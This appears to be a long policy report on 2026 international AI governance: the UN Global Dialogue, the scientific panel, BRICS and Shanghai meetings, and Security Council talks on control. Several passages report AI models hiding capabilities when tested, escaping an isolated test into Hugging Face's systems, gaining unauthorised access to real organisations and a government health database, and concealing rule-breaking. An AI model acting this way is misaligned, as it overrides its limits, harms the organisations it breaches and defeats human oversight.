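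In September 2024 the member states also adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which they committed to a dialogue on AI and a scientific panel. Resolution 79/325 created both in 2025, by consensus. Development was part of the Dialogue's purpose from the start. Its mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is for governments and others to discuss AI governance "with a view to" advancing the UN's development goals and closing digital divides.

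The programme's four themes were AI's social and economic effects, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and "respecting, protecting and promoting human rights". A government that did not mention rights in Geneva was therefore leaving out a subject the organisers had put on the programme.

The United States sent only a working-level delegation to Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adviser from Kratsios's office spoke there about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

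### Who could speak

EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The higher attendance figure may include people who registered but did not attend, since the UN's technology envoy told the opening session that more than 4,000 had registered.

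The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had consulted for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. Companies and civil society groups could contribute on the same terms as governments. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The respondents are not a representative sample, but the split suggests that a forum run by states will lean towards development even when it consults other groups.

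The United Nations website had separate registration forms for attendees and speakers. Governments and other participants who had signed up beforehand spoke in the thematic sessions, and Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that both could apply to co-chair them. In the plenary, governments spoke first. Ministers had three minutes, heads of government and representatives of groups had five, and the microphone switched off automatically when the time ran out.

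The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the first morning, contains 29 government statements. Five people then spoke from the floor, and a panel of five followed. One speaker from the floor, Luisa Franco Machado, who runs a youth-led non-profit, asked everyone aged 30 or under to stand and counted perhaps 15. She said that governments were signing multimillion-dollar contracts with the companies they were supposed to regulate.

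The panel's moderator was Whitney Baird, head of the United States Council for International Business, which represents American companies in international forums. This was a good position for a business representative, but a modest one compared with the roles companies had in the closed sessions at Bletchley or the chief executives' roundtable in Delhi. Baird mostly introduced and thanked the speakers. When the rector of the UN University complained that AI rules were uncoordinated, Baird added that fragmented rules also raise costs for companies.

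In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions praised the co-chairs but said they had few opportunities to talk directly with states. They also wanted the UN to announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead and to help participants from the Global South get visas. In April the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, had similarly asked for travel support for their representatives.

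### What the scientists reported

The scientific panel presented its preliminary report that morning. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. UN Secretary-General António Guterres stressed that the 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company, although Ressa noted that the panel includes people from industry. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The members wrote it in about six weeks and kept only what all of them could accept.

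Each of the four framings could find support in it:

- On concentration, the report estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent.
- On safety, it finds that the length of software task an AI agent can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Bengio added that some models can tell when they are being tested and hide what they can do.
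- On rights and democracy, the panel found that false claims written by AI can persuade people as well as true ones.
- On the economy, it found productivity gains in well-defined tasks, but no guarantee that these will raise productivity across a whole country.

Ressa's most vivid example concerned Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Safety evaluators, rights lawyers and development ministries could all cite this example.

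The panel made no policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its evidence. The panel's report gave governments common facts, but they used it selectively and disagreed about which facts mattered most. The Group of 77 (2026) saw the report as confirming what developing countries had long said about the concentration of computing power, data and expertise. The group's statement does not take up Bengio's warning that nobody has a technical guarantee that AI will follow human instructions. Spain's minister, by contrast, began with cyber, biological and democratic risks.

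### The statements

The Group of 77 and China called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, repeated the phrase almost exactly in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) and warned that these countries may come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data. The table below compares ten statements.

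| Speaker | Framing | Main requests | Human rights named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | Development | Capacity-building, technology transfer, voluntary finance | No |
| Group of Friends, represented by Zambia | Development | Equal right to build AI, technological sovereignty | No |
| Libya | Development | A say in the rules, a fair return on African data | No |
| Costa Rica | Development | Local capacity, a fair share of AI's value | No, but dignity and freedom |
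| Botswana | Development | Infrastructure, skills, legal safeguards | Yes |
| Guatemala | Development and rights | Resources for poorer states, indigenous languages | Yes |
| Eswatini | Development and rights | Local capacity, enforceable rules and remedies | Yes |
| El Salvador | Innovation | Regulation that builds trust and attracts investment | Yes |
| European Union | Innovation and rights | Wider AI adoption, risk-based rules | Yes |
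| Freedom Online Coalition, represented by Switzerland | Rights | Governance based on human rights law, open to all stakeholders | Yes |

None of the ten treats severe danger from advanced models as the main problem, though Georgia's president spoke of preventing existential risks. The emphasis on safety came mainly from the scientists and Guterres, who put safety first among four priorities and asked for common minimum standards for frontier systems. He also called human rights "not negotiable".

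### What a missing phrase can prove

EJIL: Talk! found references to human rights in the statements of the EU, Australia and Uruguay, but no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in those of the Group of 77 and China, the Group of Friends, Japan or Türkiye. It concluded that a rights-based approach "divides jurisdictions".

The full text of the Group of 77's statement bears this out, but the division does not run neatly between rich and poor countries. Eleven of the 29 government statements on the first morning named human rights. Five of the eleven came from the Global South: Botswana, El Salvador, Eswatini, Guatemala and Qatar. The presidents and ministers who did not use the phrase included those of Estonia and Portugal. (The count is approximate, because software produced the transcript, partly from interpreters' speech.)

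A speech that leaves out human rights is also weak evidence of that government's position. Libya's president ran out of time before he finished. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, so it is unlikely to reject the idea. With three minutes to speak, a minister may prefer to talk about something else, such as a new supercomputer.

The omission is more significant in a group text, because diplomats negotiate the wording and many governments must accept it. Uruguay, the convention's only signatory from the Global South, delivered the Group of 77's statement without human rights but included them in its own national statement. The group's text therefore seems to reflect what its members could agree on, and several of them want more. It does not show which members, if any, objected to the phrase "human rights".

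The Group of 77 called transparency, human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and respect for international law "essential", and argued that poorer countries need support to put such principles into practice. This is reasonable, since a regulator without staff cannot enforce anything. But the group also wanted full respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", and it did not ask for remedies. If the chatbot wrongly told someone that they had no right to a benefit, this agenda might give the ministry better engineers, but it would not give that person a way to appeal.

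Two African governments asked for something like an appeal process. Lesotho supported the Group of 77's statement but added that people need "accountability and redress" where AI affects fundamental rights. The prime minister of Eswatini went further, saying that voluntary principles "are not enough" and asking for "remedies that can be accessed". Eswatini is an absolute monarchy, however, and a demand at the UN does not show that citizens can use such remedies at home.

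The EU's record is also mixed. Its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), described an approach "grounded in international human rights law", but also an "AI-first approach", very large computing centres and a "sovereign AI ecosystem". It did not mention that EU governments had given final approval a week earlier to delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Spain's minister told the plenary that Europe had just "corrected and expanded" the Act, and gave the new ban on sexual deepfakes as the example.

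### Two answers to the Group of 77

Switzerland's minister spoke partly for the Freedom Online Coalition. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the coalition warned that AI is already helping to "suppress dissent, enable unlawful surveillance" and spread disinformation. It urged governments not to use AI for censorship or against journalists and human rights defenders. Its concern with abuse by governments is the main difference from the Group of 77 and the Group of Friends, which described governments mostly as builders and regulators of AI and said little about such abuse.

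The coalition also asked for more investment in capacity-building, more cooperation among developing countries and support for the African Union's AI strategy. In doing so, it accepted much of the development agenda. The Group of 77 did not adopt the coalition's language on rights to a similar extent.

Civil society groups from the Global South offered a different answer. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance are both networks of such groups, according to the Third World Network. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) summarises what they jointly asked for, which they called "rights-based development". They had five demands:

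- an end to "AI extractivism", meaning the use of poorer countries' labour, minerals, land, energy and water for systems those countries do not control
- common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate agreements under which richer states carry more of the burden
- action against the impunity of companies that control data and AI
- rules on data that produce a fairer distribution between countries
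- investment in public computing power for the whole world

Like the Group of 77, the two networks object to concentration and want computing power for the South. But they blame "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations", which they say control over 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity. The Group of 77 and China named no company or country. A coalition that speaks together with China would find it hard to criticise Chinese companies, even if other members wanted to.

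Both networks also helped write the civil society report published after the meeting, which asks governments to treat AI governance as a human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one". The five coalitions behind it want companies and states to assess a system's effects on rights before using it. They also want people to have a clear way to challenge decisions, and they want bans on uses such as mass biometric surveillance. Their argument leaves room for both development and rights. For example, they propose that capacity-building should include the capacity to protect human rights, so a programme that trains a ministry's engineers could also train the official who hears complaints.

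### Can everyone agree on access?

An EJIL: Talk! post identifies universal access to AI, together with the capacity to govern it, as the one theme that could unite the Dialogue. Access fits the UN's development work and, according to the post, "could actually deliver some commitments". The statements partly support this view. Hardly any speaker opposed wider access, and even American officials, who reject global governance, want other countries to adopt AI.

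Speakers meant different things by access to AI. Business groups wanted governments to invest in electricity, broadband, data and skills so that more people could use AI. The *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published by AFICTA, an African technology industry alliance, also called for flexible rules, "market-driven standards" and public-private partnerships, but did not mention human rights. China's minister offered open models such as DeepSeek's. The Group of 77 wanted technology transfer and finance. Libya's president compared African data to natural resources that outsiders should not exploit without benefit to Africans.

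The Group of Friends also urged states to refrain from "unilateral economic measures" that violate international law, a demand the United States could hardly accept. Developing countries often use the phrase against sanctions, and China could apply it to American controls on chip exports. Like agreement on rights, agreement on access therefore weakens as the proposals become more specific.

It is also unclear who would pay. Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, and that public investment in developing countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error" by comparison. More than 20 governments had nominated centres for a UN capacity-building network, and he would soon send the General Assembly recommendations for the global AI fund he had proposed in Delhi. But even the Group of 77 asked only for "voluntary" financing,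 so a rich government can support universal access without contributing any money.

### A forum without decisions

The Dialogue cannot make rules or allocate money. Its main written result is the co-chairs' summary, which, like the chair's summary at Bletchley, is not binding. According to CADE, the summary covers AI divides, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation. It notes calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, and for countries to be able to shape AI as well as use it. Co-chairs can include both access and rights more easily than negotiators could, because no government has to accept every sentence.

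Several speakers were impatient with this. Algeria's minister said that principles were not sufficient without mechanisms and measurable progress. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI scientist who had served on an earlier UN advisory body, complained that people had discussed the same questions five years before and solved none of them. Experts convened by Brookings after the meeting were more positive overall, and some saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract and pointed out that the panel has a three-year mandate, while the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in May 2027.

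The UN could improve coordination without new powers. On the second day, its agencies launched an expanded catalogue of their AI projects and training courses. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of that session, a UNESCO official counted 623 initiatives, of which only 87 involved more than one UN body. A ministry looking for help can now search one website, though the catalogue adds no money or computing power.

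The forum also let governments compare practical arrangements. The founder of Amini, a technology company, described its work for the government of Barbados, including an assistant that helps citizens use public services. Sensitive government data stay in the country, local developers can build on the open-source code, and each contract requires the company to train local staff to take over, usually within two to three years. A speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation had asked who can still run the model in a donated health system when the grant ends. Amini's terms address that question, although the founder was promoting the company's own product and did not explain how a citizen could contest a wrong answer.

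Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence proposed that governments combine access with protection by setting up independent evaluation bodies, adapting the tests to local needs, and refusing public contracts to any supplier whose system does not meet the requirements. The government with the benefits chatbot could adopt this rule without a UN decision if it could find independent evaluators who speak the country's languages.

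## BRICS and Shanghai, 2026: open models, access and a call for independent evaluation

On 17 July 2026, ten days after the UN Dialogue ended in Geneva, China opened the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. There it made poorer countries a more tangible offer of open models, training courses and a new international organisation.

China had prepared this offer at the 2025 conference, where Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation and the government published a 13-point action plan covering digital infrastructure, open source and help with skills as well as safety. In 2026 President Xi Jinping gave the keynote. The meeting's outcome document, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), lists among the guests the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and UN Secretary-General António Guterres.

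### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July, the day before the conference opened, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of other governments signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Photographs published by the Bulgarian news agency BTA (2026) show Guterres posing with them afterwards. His presence helped China present WAICO as a partner of the UN rather than a rival.

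WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai and is open to all countries. According to the chair's statement, its purpose is to help Global South countries develop AI faster and become better at using and governing it. Its principles include equality and respect for national sovereignty, much as the BRICS leaders had wanted in Rio. The statement does not mention a budget or any power to examine models.

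By September the group had nearly 30 countries, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, a summary of a Japan Times report. That is a modest start, since 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the conference. Xi was still recruiting members at the BRICS summit that month. Governments usually have to ratify such an agreement as well as sign it, which can take a long time, as it has with the Council of Europe's convention.

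WAICO also adds another body to a field where the BRICS leaders had wanted less duplication. It could avoid competing with the UN by keeping to training and practical help, but its stated purpose includes governance too.

### Guardrails without an inspector

The chair's non-binding statement has 15 points. The first two are about industry and favour an "enterprise-led, market-driven" system of innovation and a "token economy", named after the small units of text by which developers commonly charge for language models. Later points support open-source communities, greener computing centres, workers' dignity and more help for developing countries.

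The chair's statement also addresses severe risks more directly than the New Delhi AI declaration did in February. It describes frontier AI as a potential threat to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It says leading AI companies should develop their models "with prudence" and give them "necessary guardrails". It also says AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide, and their actions should be traceable. However, the statement sets no danger thresholds and provides for no outside evaluators. The companies at Seoul had at least promised to publish thresholds, though some never did.

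The rights in the statement are those of workers, countries and data owners, and the phrase "human rights" does not appear. The statement supports protecting personal information but offers no remedy to people wronged by an AI system.

Some of the points on trade would directly help Chinese exporters. One is a call for stable supply chains and fair competition for companies from all countries, which matters most to companies facing foreign bans and export controls. Under another, governments would recognise each other's technical standards. If Kenya accepted a Chinese safety test, for example, a Chinese supplier would not have to pay for a second one in Nairobi. A Kenyan start-up selling to China could benefit in the same way, but far fewer companies are in that position.

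The same month, BRICS members signed an agreement in Bengaluru to cooperate on standards. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) calls this the bloc's first joint move into international AI standards.

### Free models as aid and as industrial policy

If the government with the benefits chatbot chooses an open Chinese model instead of the foreign company's service, it may pay no licence fee. The developer also cannot switch off the copy the ministry has downloaded, which is an advantage for a country worried about sanctions.

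The developer benefits too, though more slowly. Local programmers learn its tools, so when the ministry later needs cloud services, a larger system or repairs, a Chinese supplier is the obvious choice. An American company that charges for access also has to compete with a free product.

A good training course can likewise reduce the "passive dependency" that Belli warns about, but it also introduces officials to Chinese suppliers.

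The China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center, which Xi announced in 2024, has held 55 events to match supply and demand for AI companies and trained 105 senior officials in 58 countries, according to China Daily. That is an average of fewer than two officials per country, enough to build a network of contacts but not a technical workforce. Xu Shan, an expert at the centre, said cooperation could bring benefits such as pest detection for remote farmers and AI-assisted diagnosis in hospitals short of doctors. Xu called it the "ultimate test" whether people really benefit, which counts of events and trainees do not measure.

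Chinese companies also use the Shanghai conference to prepare for foreign markets. At its 2025 "Win-Win BRICS" forum, the centre launched a committee of companies and a framework for AI firms going abroad. Wei Liang of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, said in China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) that the framework was meant "to better guide the global expansion of AI enterprises".

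At the same forum a year later, Roman Serov, chief operating officer of BRICS's New Development Bank, announced that the bank's next five-year strategy would give priority to the digital economy and support AI infrastructure (New Development Bank, *NDB at World Artificial Intelligence Conference WAIC 2026*, 2026). The leaders at Rio had pledged no money, so the bank's support could help members that need data centres. Some of the loans might also pay for Chinese equipment.

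The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) lists industrial development alongside global governance among the event's results. In Geneva, the ITU sold companies places at a UN event, whereas in Shanghai the host government wanted its own companies to find customers abroad. No public evidence shows that a company shaped the chair's statement, but companies had little need to because the host was so committed to AI exports.

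The American offer in Delhi was similar in structure. Washington proposed loans, volunteers and export packages, while China proposes open models and courses. Both governments promise sovereignty to countries that use their suppliers' technology.

Chinese scholars justify the emphasis on access by arguing that it should come first. Jiang Qingquan of Xiamen University of Technology told China Daily that the world must ask how all countries can get and use AI "before discussing its regulation". This is partly right, since a regulator has little to regulate in a country with no AI systems, but harm can begin on the first day of use. The faulty Tigrinya translations that Ressa described gave people access to AI in their language, but a clinic relying on them would have needed protection at once. The Shanghai chair's statement instead calls on governments to develop laws, monitoring and emergency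 responses while they expand the use of AI.

### The AI passage in the New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the 18th BRICS summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026, seven months after the AI summit there. Iran and the United Arab Emirates disagreed over the conflict in West Asia, but after negotiations the members adopted the New Delhi Declaration by consensus on the first day (Business Standard, *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus*, 2026). AI was one of many subjects in the declaration, which has 140 paragraphs (Sputnik Türkiye, *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni*, 2026).

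The leaders' declaration recognises that AI presents "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, according to Xinhua's English report, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). Xinhua's longer summary, in People's Daily Online's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026), adds that the leaders consider using AI for growth and social welfare essential to a fair and prosperous future for countries, especially those in the Global South. It also says they credit the Shanghai conference with strengthening international cooperation. Chinese state media selected the contents of the summary, which also includes praise for China's tariff policy and biodiversity fund, so it may exaggerate China's place in the declaration. The Japan Times report describes a more general call for cooperation to make AI accessible, safe, secure, inclusive and reliable.

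These accounts suggest that the bloc kept the central idea of its 2025 Rio statement, that AI is a chance for development and poorer countries must share in it. The praise for Shanghai is new, since the Rio statement did not single out any country's conference. None of the accounts mentions payment to copyright owners, audits for bias, AI's energy use or artificial general intelligence, all of which the leaders covered in Rio.

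The shorter treatment does not mean that BRICS has abandoned those demands, since the leaders had a separate text for AI in Rio and a general declaration has less room. But they could have turned the earlier requests into a budget, a deadline or a new body in New Delhi, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they did.

One of the Rio concerns reappears in a passage on digital technology. The leaders ask for joint efforts against misinformation, hate speech and deepfakes, according to *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026), a report by SAnews, the South African government's news agency. They want an "open, safe, secure" digital environment that respects each country's "sovereignty and national security". As in Rio, the bloc's main declaration refers to human rights. It supports a UN system that protects them and fundamental freedoms "while respecting national circumstances", according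 to the English text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026).

Much of the AI passage seems to predate the summit. The bloc's foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May and issued BRICS's *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document* (2026). The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) reports similar ideas in that document, including opportunities for growth and cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. Officials had therefore settled the general direction four months before the leaders arrived, and before a summer in which AI developers reported serious safety failures.

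### Xi's open-source community and Ramaphosa's evaluators

At the summit, two presidents went well beyond the agreed text. Xi proposed a BRICS "community" for open-source AI, in which members would cooperate on developing and applying large language models. China would hold seminars and training courses for members. He criticised countries that use blacklists, closed ecosystems and technology curbs to disrupt supply chains, a clear reference to the United States.

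President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa began instead with the dangers. In SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he asked leaders to listen to what the developers of the most powerful systems "are themselves telling us". He listed cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, manipulation, mass surveillance, lost jobs and systems that people may struggle to control. He agreed with Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI companies need external checks, audits and government oversight, and pointed out that airlines, drug makers, nuclear plants and banks already accept them.

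| | Xi Jinping | Cyril Ramaphosa |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Closed models and technology curbs | AI that people can no longer understand, supervise or control |
| Proposed institution | BRICS community for open-source AI | International mechanism for independent scientific evaluation |
| For developing countries | Joint work on models, seminars, courses | Investment in their own "sovereign AI capacity" |
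| Safeguards | A balance between development and security | Human control, mandatory incident reports, stronger safeguards as capability rises |

Ramaphosa's proposal combines the kind of testing planned at Bletchley with the access that the BRICS leaders demanded in Rio. South Africa was not one of the three African governments at Bletchley.

The main difficulty would be getting the models. BRICS cannot order an American company to hand over an unreleased system, and even Britain had to wait months for access that companies had promised. But evaluators could start with open models, which anyone can download. A BRICS evaluation body could test Chinese ones for a health ministry in Brazil or Ethiopia, in the languages its patients speak. Mandatory incident reports would be harder, because each member would need a law requiring companies to file them. Ramaphosa also did not propose a way for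 individuals to complain, so someone misinformed by the benefits chatbot would still depend on national law.

The two proposals could support each other. Open models make independent evaluation easier, and evaluation would give governments more reason to trust free Chinese models. The proposals conflict once a model is dangerous enough to need strict safeguards, because a developer can monitor or withdraw a service it hosts but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. If safeguards get stricter as models become more capable, as Ramaphosa wants, they may eventually rule out free release.

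Beijing appears to see this problem. The Japan Times report also cites official commentary in favor of China restricting access to the most powerful features of AI models. China may therefore share good open models with its partners but keep its most capable systems closed, which would limit the independence that open source can bring.

*South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, accurately quotes all the main elements of Ramaphosa's proposal, including incident reports. But it leaves out his list of dangers and his reference to Amodei, and mentions AI's growing power mainly as a source of productivity and progress. A reader could mistake a demand for external checks on AI companies for a general plea for cooperation.

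### Did either proposal enter the declaration?

Xi got only slightly more from the declaration than Ramaphosa did. According to the Japan Times report, it praised the Shanghai conference and took note of another Chinese idea, a BRICS network for cooperation on digital ecosystems, but did not explicitly endorse Xi's AI plans.

Ramaphosa made his proposal on 13 September, a day after the leaders adopted the declaration, so the speech came too late to change it. South African negotiators could have raised the idea earlier, but neither SAnews nor Xinhua reports that they did. Published accounts of the declaration's AI passage do not mention independent evaluation or incident reports, but this is weak evidence that anyone kept the proposal out, since South Africa may not have asked for it in time.

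The leaders were open to South African ideas in other fields. In paragraph 15 of the declaration, published by Xinhua as *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), they note a proposal by South Africa and Brazil for an international panel on inequality. The idea grew out of South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025, so it had almost a year to win support. Diplomats can cite the paragraph at the next meeting, although it does not create the panel.

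South Africa had also worked on AI during its G20 presidency, through a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. As its name suggests, the task force treated AI mainly as a development issue. In his New Delhi speech, Ramaphosa kept that focus but also addressed severe risks. He did not present the evaluation mechanism as a G20 result, and the outcome of the presidency he mentioned concerned disaster risk. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, took over the G20 for 2026, so BRICS was probably a more promising place to propose the mechanism.

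### Access during a debate about slowing down

The harshest criticism of the summit concerned its timing. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion article in an Indian newspaper, Mithun MK (2026) called the promises of access and digital skills necessary. But MK criticized BRICS for discussing how societies could adopt AI while the people building it were warning that its development had become reckless. Amodei had called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed him.

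MK based this argument on recent incidents rather than predictions of extinction. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That rate is very low, but developers run such tests constantly, and a single intrusion into a hospital or a bank could do great damage.

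The criticism is fair to the declaration, which according to MK recognises AI's risks but does not restrain frontier development. It is less fair to the summit as a whole, because Ramaphosa, whom MK does not mention, had presented the developers' warnings to the leaders and proposed a response.

A slowdown could also hurt the countries that BRICS wants to help. MK acknowledged that a pause might let American and Chinese companies preserve their lead and "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". The bloc's science academies, in INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), describe AI capability as already concentrated in a few countries and firms. The proposal's best-known supporters lead some of those firms, which invites the suspicion Amba Kak voiced at Bletchley that large developers want rules that entrench their own position.

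Whether a pause would keep today's leaders ahead depends on what it restricts. If governments limited only models above a very high level of capability, the leaders would have to wait while an Indian or Brazilian developer caught up. If they limited every large training run, or required inspections that only rich companies could afford, latecomers would suffer most. A ban on releasing strong open models would also hurt poorer countries, many of which rely on them instead of building their own from scratch.

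MK therefore proposed a temporary pause with a fixed review date, independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and agreed thresholds that would trigger more testing or a halt. MK argued that India should combine these limits with public computing power, wider access and systems in local languages. This resembles Ramaphosa's combination of safeguards and investment, but MK wanted India to negotiate it directly with the United States, China and other frontier states. MK also questioned India's record, because the Modi government had organised forums and declarations on AI without publicly arguing that some progress might need to slow.

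The bloc's next statement, made by representatives of the BRICS parliaments on 27 October, again supported fair access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). China takes over the BRICS presidency in 2027 and will host the next summit. Its state media have suggested AI, the digital economy and green development as themes. As host, China can promote its open-source community from the start of the year. South Africa will have time to propose independent evaluation before negotiators finish the text, but it will need the consent of China, whose companies would be among the first to be evaluated.

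## Talks on human control, autumn 2026: safety returns among the powerful

On 23 September 2026, two developers of the most powerful AI systems addressed the UN Security Council, ten days after President Ramaphosa had asked the BRICS leaders to listen to such developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council's members, "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). In February, governments in New Delhi had adopted a declaration that did not mention AI safety. By autumn the subject was back at the top of the agenda, but mostly in small meetings: the 15-member Council, talks between the American and Chinese presidents, and conversations between the British prime minister and company heads.

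### What changed over the summer

In the best-known incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, its models left an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, named three conditions for it, all of which had now come together outside a laboratory: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

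The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

Two days later Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. In that month's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. Many of them were concerned with accountability or fair access, so the number does not measure support for the safety framing. But advocates of that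 framing could now point to real intrusions, while at Bletchley they had relied largely on forecasts.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and several rivals had called for slower progress. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) pointed out that this undercuts the industry's usual argument that companies are trapped in a race. She also cited Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as a sign that American technology companies were not united behind the request.

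In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of the model rather than of the company running it. They argued that this makes corporate misconduct look like a technical mystery and sidelines a familiar remedy, corporate liability. Entman's account of framing fits this dispute well, because attributing the same event to a different cause leads to a different remedy.

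The criticism is partly unfair, since the panel did point to neglected cybersecurity, and one member recommended the incident reporting and independent scrutiny that aviation and medicine use. But Tucker and colleagues were right to worry about liability, which would give the victim of a breach a claim against the developer. Neither the American and Chinese announcements that followed nor the British proposal mentions liability.

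### Company heads at the Security Council

France used its September presidency of the Council to call the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Four outsiders briefed the members: Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Three of the four run AI companies, and none represents a rights organisation. Even the closed session at Bletchley had included three people from civil society.

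Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what Amodei and Altman asked for. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, common tests for dangerous models, and a system for notifying governments of serious incidents. Altman asked for common standards, including for measuring capabilities. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

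Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was breached in July, proposed a different remedy, which was to require developers to share full records of what their agents do. He saw the greatest danger in an "asymmetry" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend Hugging Face, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they turned to an open model from China.

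Each of these remedies suits the person proposing it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, and Roytburg notes that the testing regime they want would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. Hugging Face hosts open models. Self-interest does not make any of these remedies wrong, but the Council heard no outside speaker who could have argued for others, such as compensation or a right of appeal.

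The governments disagreed about what to do. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the company heads were right to warn that preventing disasters could not be left to them. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, promoted open-source models and warned against forcing countries to choose sides. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia wanted each state to set its own controls and the dialogue to stay between governments.

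Speakers from the Global South argued for both safety and access to technology. Pakistan's foreign minister supported human control but added that countries must not use safety measures as "instruments of denial of technology". Poorer countries have good reason to fear this, because chip controls that slow a dangerous project can also slow one at a hospital. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned that hesitation now could end in catastrophe.

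### Washington and Beijing announce a dialogue

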